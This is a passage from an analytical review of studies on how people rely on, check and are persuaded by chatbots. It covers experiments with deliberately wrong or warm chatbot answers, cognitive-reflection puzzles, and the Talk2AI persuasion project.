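Participants in the countries task could not look anything up, but people who doubt a chatbot's answer at home can check it online. In an experiment on factual questions, Yazan and colleagues let participants do this and recorded which web pages they visited.

### Six questions chosen to mislead

The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with four options. Every question came with an answer from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. They earned a 10 pence bonus for each question they answered correctly.

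The researchers also randomly assigned each participant a warm or a neutral chatbot. The warm one began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to discuss the topic further. Both gave the same information, because the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers.

The researchers had hoped to use questions that earlier chatbots got wrong, but newer models answered most of these correctly. They therefore wrote five of the six questions themselves, about details that chatbots and websites often confuse. One asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory, not a country. All the wrong answers were the most common misleading ones in search results.

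Seeing a right answer instead of a wrong one multiplied the odds of choosing correctly by nearly eight. Because the right and wrong answers were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the chatbot influenced people even when they could use the web. It is less clear how much harm the wrong answers did, because no group worked without a chatbot. Some people who chose French Guiana might have found that answer on a website and chosen it without the chatbot.

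The experiment may also understate overreliance. The researchers removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they took this as a sign of low effort. Some of these people may have been the ones who overrelied on the chatbot most.

### Checking as a habit

Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites (excluding other chatbots and AI search summaries) for all six questions, 54 for only some, and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether someone visited a website (log-odds coefficient 0.02, p = 0.92). This is not surprising, since people often can't tell that an answer is wrong before checking it.

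The researchers also estimated how much the tendency to check varied between people and between questions. The estimated variation between questions was zero. The published figures imply that, after accounting for factors such as trust, about 90% of the remaining variation was between people.

When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Another 33 said they always checked, and 51 did not mention checking. The browsing records show far fewer selective checkers, at least on ordinary websites.

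These habits may not carry over to other situations. The six questions were all difficult and factual, and people answered them in one sitting of about 20 minutes. Someone who looked up all six might check nothing when asking for a recipe. Some participants may also have used a separate browser window to avoid tracking, which would make it look as if they never checked.

### How often people check in everyday life

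On any one question, about 62% of participants visited at least one outside page, probably encouraged by the search button and the bonus. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey in which 890 Americans gave usable answers to an open-ended question about checking. Three quarters said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

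The reasons people gave suggest that many decide case by case whether to check. Some checked only when the subject was important or when other people would see the result. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but this approach will not catch a plausible mistake on an unfamiliar subject. Others had stopped checking as they came to trust AI.

Click records suggest much less checking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary on only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over ChatGPT's sources about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%.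 Both rates were lower for the other chatbots.

Clicks on cited sources are a poor measure of checking. The chatbot in the six-question experiment always provided links, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited were ones it had linked to. People who wanted to check mostly looked elsewhere. Many everyday searches are also too trivial to check. People probably check less often in everyday use than they did in the experiment, but click records don't show how much less.

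### Trust helps when the chatbot is right and hurts when it is wrong

At the end of the experiment, participants rated how much they agreed with four statements about chatbots in general, such as "AI chatbots are reliable." Their average trust was 3.43 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.15.

The table shows how trust and other factors were related to people's answers. It gives log-odds coefficients, with statistically significant ones in bold. Each coefficient compares people or answers one standard deviation apart, except for warmth, which compares the warm chatbot with the neutral one. When the chatbot was right, agreeing with it was the same as answering correctly.

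| | Agreeing when the chatbot was right | Agreeing when it was wrong | Answering correctly when it was wrong | Answering correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | **0.54** | **0.71** | **−0.37** | 0.06 |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | **−1.55** | **−1.87** | **0.91** | **−0.17** |
| Warm chatbot | 0.66 | **0.72** | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot literacy | −0.15 | −0.15 | **0.41** | 0.14 |
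| Visits to other AI sources | **0.53** | −0.16 | 0.11 | **0.20** |
| Visits to ordinary websites | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

People who trusted the chatbot more accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Because the chatbot was right half the time, these relationships largely cancelled out, and trust had no significant relationship with overall accuracy.

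People who trusted the chatbot more therefore accepted more of its answers, but there is no sign that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong, trust was less strongly related to accuracy than to agreement with the chatbot, partly because the questions had four options, so someone who rejected French Guiana could still choose one of the two other wrong countries.

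As with the three users described earlier, accepting more answers helps only if the chatbot is accurate enough. Berger and colleagues' signal detection model shows how accurate it has to be. Suppose a question has two options, a person is right with probability *h*, and the AI is right with probability *a*, independently of the person. Suppose also that higher trust makes the person accept an extra share *t* of the AI's answers when the two disagree, whether or not the AI is right. The person gains *t*(1 − *h*)*a* from the cases where only the AI was right and loses *th*(1 − *a*) from the cases where only the person was. The gain is larger than the loss whenever *a* is greater than *h*, so the extra trust helps if the AI is more accurate than the person.

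We can use the published coefficients from the six-question experiment to estimate roughly how accuracy varied with trust. For a typical participant, one standard deviation more trust was associated with an increase from about 75% to 84% correct when the chatbot was right, and a decrease from about 15% to 11% when it was wrong. If the same relationships held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the more trusting person would score about 7 percentage points higher.

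### Did the trust come first?

People with more trust also visited ordinary websites less often. Averaged over people with very different checking habits, the coefficient of −2.72 suggests that someone with average trust would visit a website on about 55% of questions, and someone one standard deviation higher on about 35%. The coefficient makes the difference look larger because it compares people who otherwise have the same checking habits.

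The link between higher trust and less checking may exist because checking lowered people's trust, not because trust made them check less. Participants rated their trust after the task, by which time those who had checked may have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong. One participant explained a general distrust of chatbots by saying that they were "mostly wrong", which may well refer to the answers in the experiment.

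Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided this problem by asking about trust before each decision. In the part of their research that tested this, 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions, all with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared each rating with the participant's decision on the next problem.

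When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The science questions gave a similar pattern. Participants rated their trust before making their decisions, so the decisions can't have caused the ratings. But the researchers did not control how much each person trusted the AI. Doctors who knew less about the diseases may have trusted the AI more and also been less able to spot its mistakes.

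People's trust in an AI in the moment may matter more than their general attitudes toward AI. In an experiment on planning with AI advice, Colombatto and colleagues found that people's general beliefs about AI predicted whether they asked for advice, but hardly predicted whether they relied on it once they had it. Someone who thinks highly of AI may still reject a suggestion that looks poor.

The evidence that trust reduces checking is weaker than the evidence that it increases acceptance. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots every day. About two thirds agreed that they double-checked chatbot information before acting on it, and their answers were unrelated to how much they trusted chatbots (r = 0.01). When Pyae excluded five people who gave every item the same rating, the correlation was −0.12, with a plausible range from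 −0.28 to 0.04. A small negative relationship is therefore possible, but the browsing records in the six-question experiment suggest a much stronger one.

The two results may differ because Pyae asked people what they usually did, with one question about trust and one about checking. People's descriptions of their own checking did not match their behavior well in the six-question experiment. The browsing records may also exaggerate the effect of trust, because some people lost trust by checking.

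### How hard was the question for the chatbot?

After each question in the experiment, participants reported how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. This is the closest measure of perceived competence, which the experiment did not measure directly. Someone who thinks a question is easy for the chatbot in effect thinks the chatbot is competent to answer it.

This rating was more strongly related to agreement than anything else the researchers measured. Across all the answers, the odds of agreeing were about one sixth as high when a question was rated one standard deviation harder, or about 1.9 points on the seven-point scale (coefficient −1.83). The odds were about three times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (coefficient 1.12). Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, unlike those in the countries task, but their agreement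 was more closely related to how capable they thought the chatbot was.

Participants were not very accurate at judging which questions were easy for the chatbot. They did worst on the question about the year in which a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers also found this question the hardest for chatbots, because many sources give 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access, instead of 2009, when France recognized it as a right. But participants rated it the second easiest of the six for the chatbot.

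Doubting the chatbot made people more accurate when it was wrong, but reduced their accuracy by slightly more when it was right. As a result, people who thought the questions were hard for the chatbot were somewhat less accurate overall. Trust showed the reverse pattern.

However, participants gave the rating after choosing an answer, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Someone who had just rejected the chatbot's answer, or found a website contradicting it, might say the question was hard for the chatbot because of that disagreement, whatever they had thought beforehand.

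In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to estimate a simulated AI's accuracy as they worked through 30 decisions on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. For each decision, people could accept the AI's output or act on their own. An estimate that was 10 percentage points higher went with 17% to 20% higher odds of accepting the output on the next decision.

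This supports the view that perceived competence predicts reliance and is not just an excuse people give afterwards. But the relationship was much weaker than the one for the difficulty rating. Moving from complete disbelief in the AI's accuracy to complete confidence multiplied the odds of accepting its output by five or six, about as much as a change of one standard deviation in the difficulty rating. The gap may be due partly to hindsight and partly to the fact that people rated the difficulty of one specific question but estimated accuracy for a whole type of task.

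Biswas and colleagues also found that confidence in one's own ability reduced reliance when beliefs about the AI were held constant. General trust in automation predicted more reliance, but AI literacy and need for cognition did not reliably predict it.

### Did warmth make wrong answers more convincing?

Participants had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer from the warm chatbot as from the neutral one (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more inclined to agree with the chatbot without their noticing, especially when other sources conflict with it. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained their decisions, and four of them saw it as a bad sign. But others may have noticed the warmth and left it out of their short written answers.

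Warmth had almost the same relationship with agreement when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057) as when it was wrong. Only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant, but both were close to the usual threshold, so there is little reason to think that warmth works mainly on wrong answers. It may have made people slightly more willing to accept any answer, though the effect on agreement across all answers was not significant (0.47, p = 0.077).

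The warm chatbot also did not significantly reduce accuracy, even when it was wrong (−0.29, p = 0.35). It may have persuaded people who would otherwise have chosen a different wrong option, which would raise agreement without lowering their scores. The result could also be due to chance, since warmth was significant in only one of the nine regressions that included it.

Participants were randomly assigned to the warm or neutral chatbot, so this should be better evidence of cause than the results for trust. But the regressions adjusted for ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, such as how hard each question was for it. If warmth changed those ratings, the adjustment could hide some of its effect or distort it. The two chatbots may also have been too similar for a good test, since participants rated the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66.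 The case that warmth increases overreliance depends on one modest result, and in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), warmth did not make an AI assistant more persuasive overall.

### Checking did not always help

People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. This is likely because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. For example, the Wikipedia page on the most biodiverse countries supported the chatbot's wrong answer to a question about South American plants. People may also have searched more when they were struggling, which would make searching look less useful than it was.

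Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) found a similar result in a smaller study, *Blending Queries and Conversations*, in which 22 people did four tasks each with both a search engine and a chatbot. The correlation between using some method of checking and answering correctly was only 0.03, though with 88 search sessions the study could have missed a modest benefit.

People who used other AI sources more, by contrast, accepted more of the chatbot's right answers but not more of its wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI against another, but their follow-up analysis, which separated differences between people from differences between one person's answers, gives a reason for caution. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used them most than on their other questions. The advantage may therefore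 come from other traits of people who consult several AI tools rather than from consulting them.

Chatbot literacy helped people answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong (0.41, p = 0.012). The researchers measured literacy by asking people to rate their familiarity with seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "prompt", rather than by testing them. More literate people did not check the chatbot's answers significantly more often, and they were not significantly less likely to accept a wrong one. Their advantage may instead have come from choosing better among the other three options after they rejected the chatbot's answer.

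## Who follows a chatbot into a reasoning error

In the experiment on factual questions, people who rejected a wrong answer often had no better one to choose. With a reasoning puzzle, someone who stops to think can find the mistake without looking anything up. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used such puzzles to study who follows a chatbot's wrong answers. In their three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at a problem.

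### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In a similar problem, a coffee and a biscuit cost $5.50 together, and the coffee costs $5 more than the biscuit. How much does the biscuit cost? Many people think of 50 cents, but then the coffee would cost $5.50 and the total would be $6. The right answer is 25 cents.

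In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven problems in a university laboratory. Of the participants, 121 worked alone, and 238 could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) if they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, and explain it briefly.

People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct, which is 25 percentage points higher, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which is about 14 points lower (15 in the paper's abstract).

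These figures include problems on which people never opened the chatbot. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, their answer matched the chatbot's 92.7% of the time if the chatbot was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. If the chatbot affected answers only when people consulted it, the 14-point fall across all problems means a fall of about 27 points on the problems where they did. On this estimate, the chatbot was responsible for only about a third of the cases in which someone gave its wrong answer. In the rest, the person would probably have got the problem wrong anyway.

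People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3%). Their accuracy, averaged over the right and wrong settings, was only about 5 points higher, so less than half of the extra confidence was justified. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

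### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning. Someone who pastes the biscuit problem into a chatbot doesn't have to work out what to calculate, as they would with a calculator. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Nave said that calculators and GPS take over particular tasks, while AI can replace thinking itself.

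Shaw and Nave used people's answers to distinguish surrender from offloading. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of cases across the three studies, which counted as surrender. In 19.7%, they rejected its answer and found the right one, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, they rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong.

These labels don't show how much anyone thought. A participant may have reasoned carefully and made the same mistake as the chatbot, or read its explanation and found it convincing. A person who accepted a result from a faulty calculator would also count as surrendering. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that people can look overreliant because they lack motivation to do the task or know too little to judge the answer, rather than because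 they trust the model too much.

### Trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence

After the problems, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning.

The table shows how the odds changed with each additional standard deviation on these measures, with statistically significant results in bold. Across the three studies, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. In the last column, a number above 1 means that this ratio was larger for people with higher scores, so their accuracy depended more on the chatbot's.

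| | Consulting the chatbot (Study 1) | Following its wrong answers once consulted (Study 1) | Dependence on the chatbot's accuracy (all studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | **1.64** | **3.47** | **2.81** |
| Need for cognition | **0.65** | 0.74 | **0.83** |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 | **0.23** | **0.69** |

People who trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot (log-odds coefficient 0.50) and, once they had, more likely to follow its wrong answers (1.25). People with a higher need for cognition were less likely to consult it (−0.43), but need for cognition had no clear relationship with following wrong answers (−0.30, p = 0.41). People with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow wrong answers (−1.49), but the link between fluid intelligence and consulting the chatbot was not quite significant (−0.36, p = 0.062).

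In the second experiment, trust again predicted both consulting the chatbot and following it. Need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not significantly predict either. The result for fluid intelligence does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because this experiment's analysis of following included correct chatbot answers, and people who reason well should accept those.

Shaw and Nave do not report how much of the difference between people these traits account for. The test statistics from the second experiment imply that trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in whether people consulted the chatbot more than once, and the other two traits for less than 1% each. In the first experiment, trust was more strongly related to following the chatbot than to consulting it, but the published results don't allow a similar estimate for following.

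Participants rated their trust only after the task, as in the six-question experiment, so following the chatbot's answers may also have influenced how much they trusted it.

The evidence on need for cognition is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research that found people with a lower need for cognition were more likely to overrely on AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Students discussed science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot, and each additional standard deviation of need for cognition lowered their chance of adopting an answer the chatbot argued for by about 4 percentage points. But need for cognition did not reliably predict reliance in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, and the relationship is reversed in the persuasion research discussed in the next section.

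How sure people are of their own answer may matter more than their general attitude to AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people were more likely to reverse a judgment after reading a model's counterarguments if they were less confident in it or found it more difficult. General trust in AI did not predict reversals. Jones and colleagues estimate that when the chatbot argued against a student's correct first answer, a student who had been 50% confident gave it up 82% of the time, compared with 60% for a student who had been 90% confident.

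### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to depend on the chatbot more. In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem and the rest had no time limit. Everyone also did one problem without the chatbot, for comparison.

The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. But people with the time limit did not consult the chatbot more often (49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% for people without the limit) or follow more of its wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6%).

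A correct chatbot raised scores, but there is little sign that it made the time limit less damaging. When the researchers combined all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with a correct one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that a correct chatbot cushions the effect of time pressure. People who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right under the time limit when it was correct, far more than people working alone, but those who used it had chosen to do so.

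### Pay and immediate feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

Among those who consulted the chatbot, people with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%). Overall, they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* of about 1.2, compared with about 0.3).

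The scores on all problems, including those on which people did not consult the chatbot, suggest why.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with pay and feedback were also much better at solving problems alone. Someone who works out that the biscuit costs 25 cents will reject an answer of 50 cents, so better reasoning could explain most of the improvement. The wrong chatbot did no less harm to this group. It lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the other group's by 12, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

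Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. Other researchers have studied the two separately, but using different problems.

Paying people for correct answers without giving them feedback had a modest effect on their chatbot use and accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, which the chatbot nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those with access to the chatbot, paid participants consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and got 17% right rather than 10%. Paid participants without the chatbot got 33% right, but were only about half as confident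 as those with it.

Feedback without pay made a larger difference in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the closest to a replication of this part of the study. In the main comparison, about 200 students discussed five questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time for some students and for the wrong answer every time for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about.

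| | Followed the final wrong answer after four right ones | Followed it after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference to whether students followed it, even after four wrong answers in a row. With feedback, students learned how reliable the chatbot had been, but this protected only those who had seen it fail. Those who had seen it succeed were especially likely to follow it into an error.

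### Was following the chatbot unreasonable?

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to tell a lapse in judgment from sensible delegation. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better source can be the best choice. In their first experiment, participants received no feedback and had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with ChatGPT.

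In the experiment, someone who accepted every answer from the chatbot would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average person working alone.

The error rate was also artificial, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to give these wrong answers, and current models rarely fail on short puzzles of this kind. Suppose people with access to a chatbot still got 71.0% of problems right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of problems the chatbot gets right, their average score would be 0.710*p* + 0.315(1 − *p*), which is higher than the 45.8% that people scored alone whenever *p* is above about 36%. If *p* were 95%, the average would be about 69%.

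Students who had seen four right answers caught fewer mistakes, so people might also catch fewer if the chatbot made them less often. But even if they missed every one, the average with the 95% chatbot would be about 67%. The film questions have a similar limitation because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model. The newer models they tried were often right on all but the hardest question.

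A higher average score is not enough reason to rely on a chatbot when a single mistake would be serious or when the purpose is to learn. In the Wharton interview, Shaw named health care and education as areas where people should not hand over their thinking. A student who copies a correct solution gets the mark without practicing the reasoning.

The trust scores are also hard to interpret, because general trust in AI differs from a judgment of how well this chatbot solves this kind of puzzle. One person might trust AI because it has solved many puzzles for them, and another because they like new technology. Both could get the same score, although only the first has evidence that bears on the biscuit problem. The researchers also didn't vary how human the chatbot seemed. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, their results therefore don't show whether humanlike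 features lead people to accept wrong answers. Asking participants before each problem how likely the chatbot was to solve it would directly measure perceived competence, which researchers could then compare with general trust as a predictor.

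## Who says a chatbot changed their mind

Unlike a reasoning puzzle, a conversation about climate change often has no single correct outcome, so researchers can study its influence by asking people whether it changed their opinion. In the Talk2AI project, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues asked 770 Italian adults this question after each of four weekly conversations with a chatbot (*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, 2026).

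### Four conversations and four questions

In spring 2025, each participant talked with a chatbot for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety (the distress some people feel when they have to do math). The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. The researchers assigned the topic and the model at random, and both stayed the same throughout.

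In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), participants opened with at least 50 words and sent ten messages in each conversation. On-screen cards encouraged them to challenge the chatbot, for example by questioning its certainty. The model received a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, and later instructions to keep its replies to about 100 words and not let the participant change the subject. Unlike most persuasion experiments, *Talk2AI* did not give the model a position to argue for.

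After each conversation, participants answered four questions on scales that went up to 100. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers the researchers' statistical model explained.

| Outcome | What participants answered | Explained by measured factors | Explained after adding a stable difference for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the initial view | How convinced they were of their initial arguments | 11% | 44% |
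| Opinion change | How much the conversation had changed their opinion on the topic | 17% | 55% |
| Perceived humanlikeness | How much it felt like talking with a human | 21% | 64% |
| Donation | How much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of giving it to an association working on the topic | 6% | 43% |

### How much lies in the person

The researchers used a mixed model, a type of regression for data with several answers from each person. It treats participant *i*'s rating in week *t* as the sum of a prediction from measured factors, a personal constant *u*ᵢ, and a remainder *e*ᵢₜ. The measured factors include age, education, personality, trust in language models, and the topic and features of the conversation, such as its emotional tone. The constant *u*ᵢ shifts all four of a person's ratings by the same amount, and *e*ᵢₜ is what remains of that week's rating after the other two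 terms.

The measured factors explain 17% of the variance in opinion change, the personal constants explain another 38%, and the remaining 45% is week-to-week variation. For perceived humanlikeness, the shares are 21%, 43% and 36%. Once we account for the measured factors, two ratings by the same person correlate at about 0.46 for opinion change and 0.54 for humanlikeness. Someone who says in the first week that the conversation changed their opinion a lot is therefore likely to say something similar in the third, mostly for reasons the measured factors don't capture.

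The published error figures imply that the opinion-change ratings had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so guessing the average for everyone would typically be off by about that much. Using all the measured factors would reduce the typical error to about 28 points, and also knowing how the person usually answers would reduce it to about 21.

The personal constants may differ because, for example, some people cared more about the topic or knew less about it. The personality questionnaire had only two statements for each trait, so some of the unexplained difference may come from traits that it measured poorly. A large personal constant doesn't show that someone is easy to persuade in general, because each participant had only one topic and one model. A person who is anxious about math might report a large change every week when the topic is math anxiety and none when it is climate change.

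Even the 17% may be slightly too high, because a regression with dozens of predictors will fit some chance patterns. When the researchers analyzed each chatbot's users separately, the measured factors explained between 23% and 26% of the variance in opinion change. Carrillo and colleagues take differences between chatbots and topics as a sign that persuasiveness depends on the combination of model, person and subject. But the separate figures could also be higher because a regression fits chance patterns more easily in a smaller group.

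The researchers also trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict the ratings. It explained 34% of the variance in opinion change and 44% in humanlikeness. It may have found patterns that the regression missed. But if participants' four sessions were split between the training and test data, the program could also have done well by matching sessions from the same person through details such as age and household size.

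### The traits that predicted each rating

In both the regression and the random forest, general trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change, and people with more trust also found the chatbot more humanlike. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more opinion change. Age was important for the other three outcomes but not for opinion change. Older participants found the chatbots more humanlike and were more convinced of their initial arguments.

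Participants in Talk2AI completed the trust questionnaire before each conversation, so the first week's trust scores can't be a result of the conversations, although later scores could be. This is an advantage over the experiments on factual questions and reasoning puzzles, where people rated their trust only afterwards.

Besides asking whether a model's answers are good, the questionnaire asks whether people would feel uncomfortable if they suddenly lost access to a language model and whether they spend a lot of time improving their prompts. A high score may come partly from enjoying chatbots or using them often, so the questionnaire is not a measure of perceived competence.

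### A habit of giving high ratings

Response style, the rating habit that complicated the comparisons between countries, may explain some of these links. Agreeing with a statement on the trust questionnaire never lowers a person's score. Someone who tends to agree with statements and move sliders to the right will appear to trust the chatbot, to have been persuaded by it and to find it humanlike.

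If the habit accounts for a share *a* of the variance in trust scores and a share *b* of the variance in opinion-change ratings, it would produce a correlation of √(*ab*) between them, even if trust and opinion change are otherwise unrelated. If it accounts for 15% of the variance in each, the correlation would be 0.15. The habit would also persist from week to week, so it would be part of the personal constants.

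The result for need for cognition is especially open to this explanation. The six statements on that questionnaire split into two groups: four on which agreement means enjoying thought, such as preferring complex problems to simple ones, and two on which agreement means the opposite, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun." A habit of agreeing would produce this split. The researchers describe the trait linked to opinion change as a search for knowledge, which suggests they mean the first group.

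Agreeableness and extraversion should be less affected, because the questionnaire had one statement in each direction for both traits. But agreeableness overlaps with trust in another way, because one of its statements is about generally trusting other people.

Carrillo and colleagues removed participants who gave the same answer to all 24 statements about trust and personality. This check would not catch someone who mostly chose 4s and 5s.

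The other two outcomes could help to test for the habit of choosing high numbers. People who report more opinion change should be less convinced of their initial arguments if they have really moved away from their first position, but more convinced if they just prefer high numbers. One participant in the published dataset's sample records gave 100 for conviction and 50 for opinion change. They may have learned something without abandoning their view, or may have had little interest in the questions. Their written answer on climate change reads like an encyclopedia entry with bullet points, and they would have kept €93 of the €100.

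### Did people who found the chatbot humanlike change their minds more?

Talk2AI shows that trust in language models predicts both perceived humanlikeness and opinion change. The regression for opinion change did not include humanlikeness as a predictor, so the reported results don't show that finding a chatbot humanlike makes people change their minds.

A better test would compare each person's answers across weeks. Suppose someone usually rates humanlikeness at 60 but rates it at 80 one week, and also reports more opinion change than usual that week. A general preference for high numbers can't be the reason, because it would affect every week. The dataset is public, so other researchers could run this comparison. It still wouldn't show which came first, since a conversation may seem more human because it changed someone's mind.

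*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) measured belief change by asking participants to rate their confidence in a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, before and after a chatbot argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an expert. In their comments at the end, 45% of this group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Belief change did not differ significantly between those who thought they had talked to a human and those who thought it was an AI. Talk2AI measured something different, which was how humanlike people found a chatbot when they knew it was one.

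### Can chatbots persuade only susceptible people?

The title of the main Talk2AI paper says that chatbots can persuade only people with certain traits, but the study can't establish this. At most, it shows that reported opinion change rises with trust and certain other traits. People with low trust could report less change than others and still have changed their minds. Supporting the word "only" would require evidence that conversations had no effect on people without these traits.

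That would require a comparison group, and every participant in Talk2AI used a chatbot. Writing about math anxiety every week for a month might change someone's view of it no matter who replies. The question about opinion change also doesn't specify a direction, so a person who became more certain of their original view could reasonably give a high rating.

People's convictions barely changed over the four weeks. Those who began highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less convinced. The researchers did not ask about conviction until after the first conversation, so they could not tell whether that conversation had weakened it. Carrillo and colleagues say the opinion-change rating is better understood as people's sense of having been influenced than as a measure of lasting change.

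The people who stayed to the end may also have been unusual. The researchers invited 2,545 people, but only 814 completed all four weeks, and 770 remained after quality checks. Those who dropped out may have liked chatbots less or found the conversations unconvincing, and the study can't show how they would have answered.

### Experiments that measured opinions before and after

In other experiments, researchers measured people's opinions before and after a conversation instead of asking whether they had changed their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. In the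 first two studies, talking to a persuasive AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did.

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to a human. This suggests that the effect was not limited to a small group of susceptible people. The AI was also significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, although this does not show that it persuaded everyone equally. Its effect was mostly temporary, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

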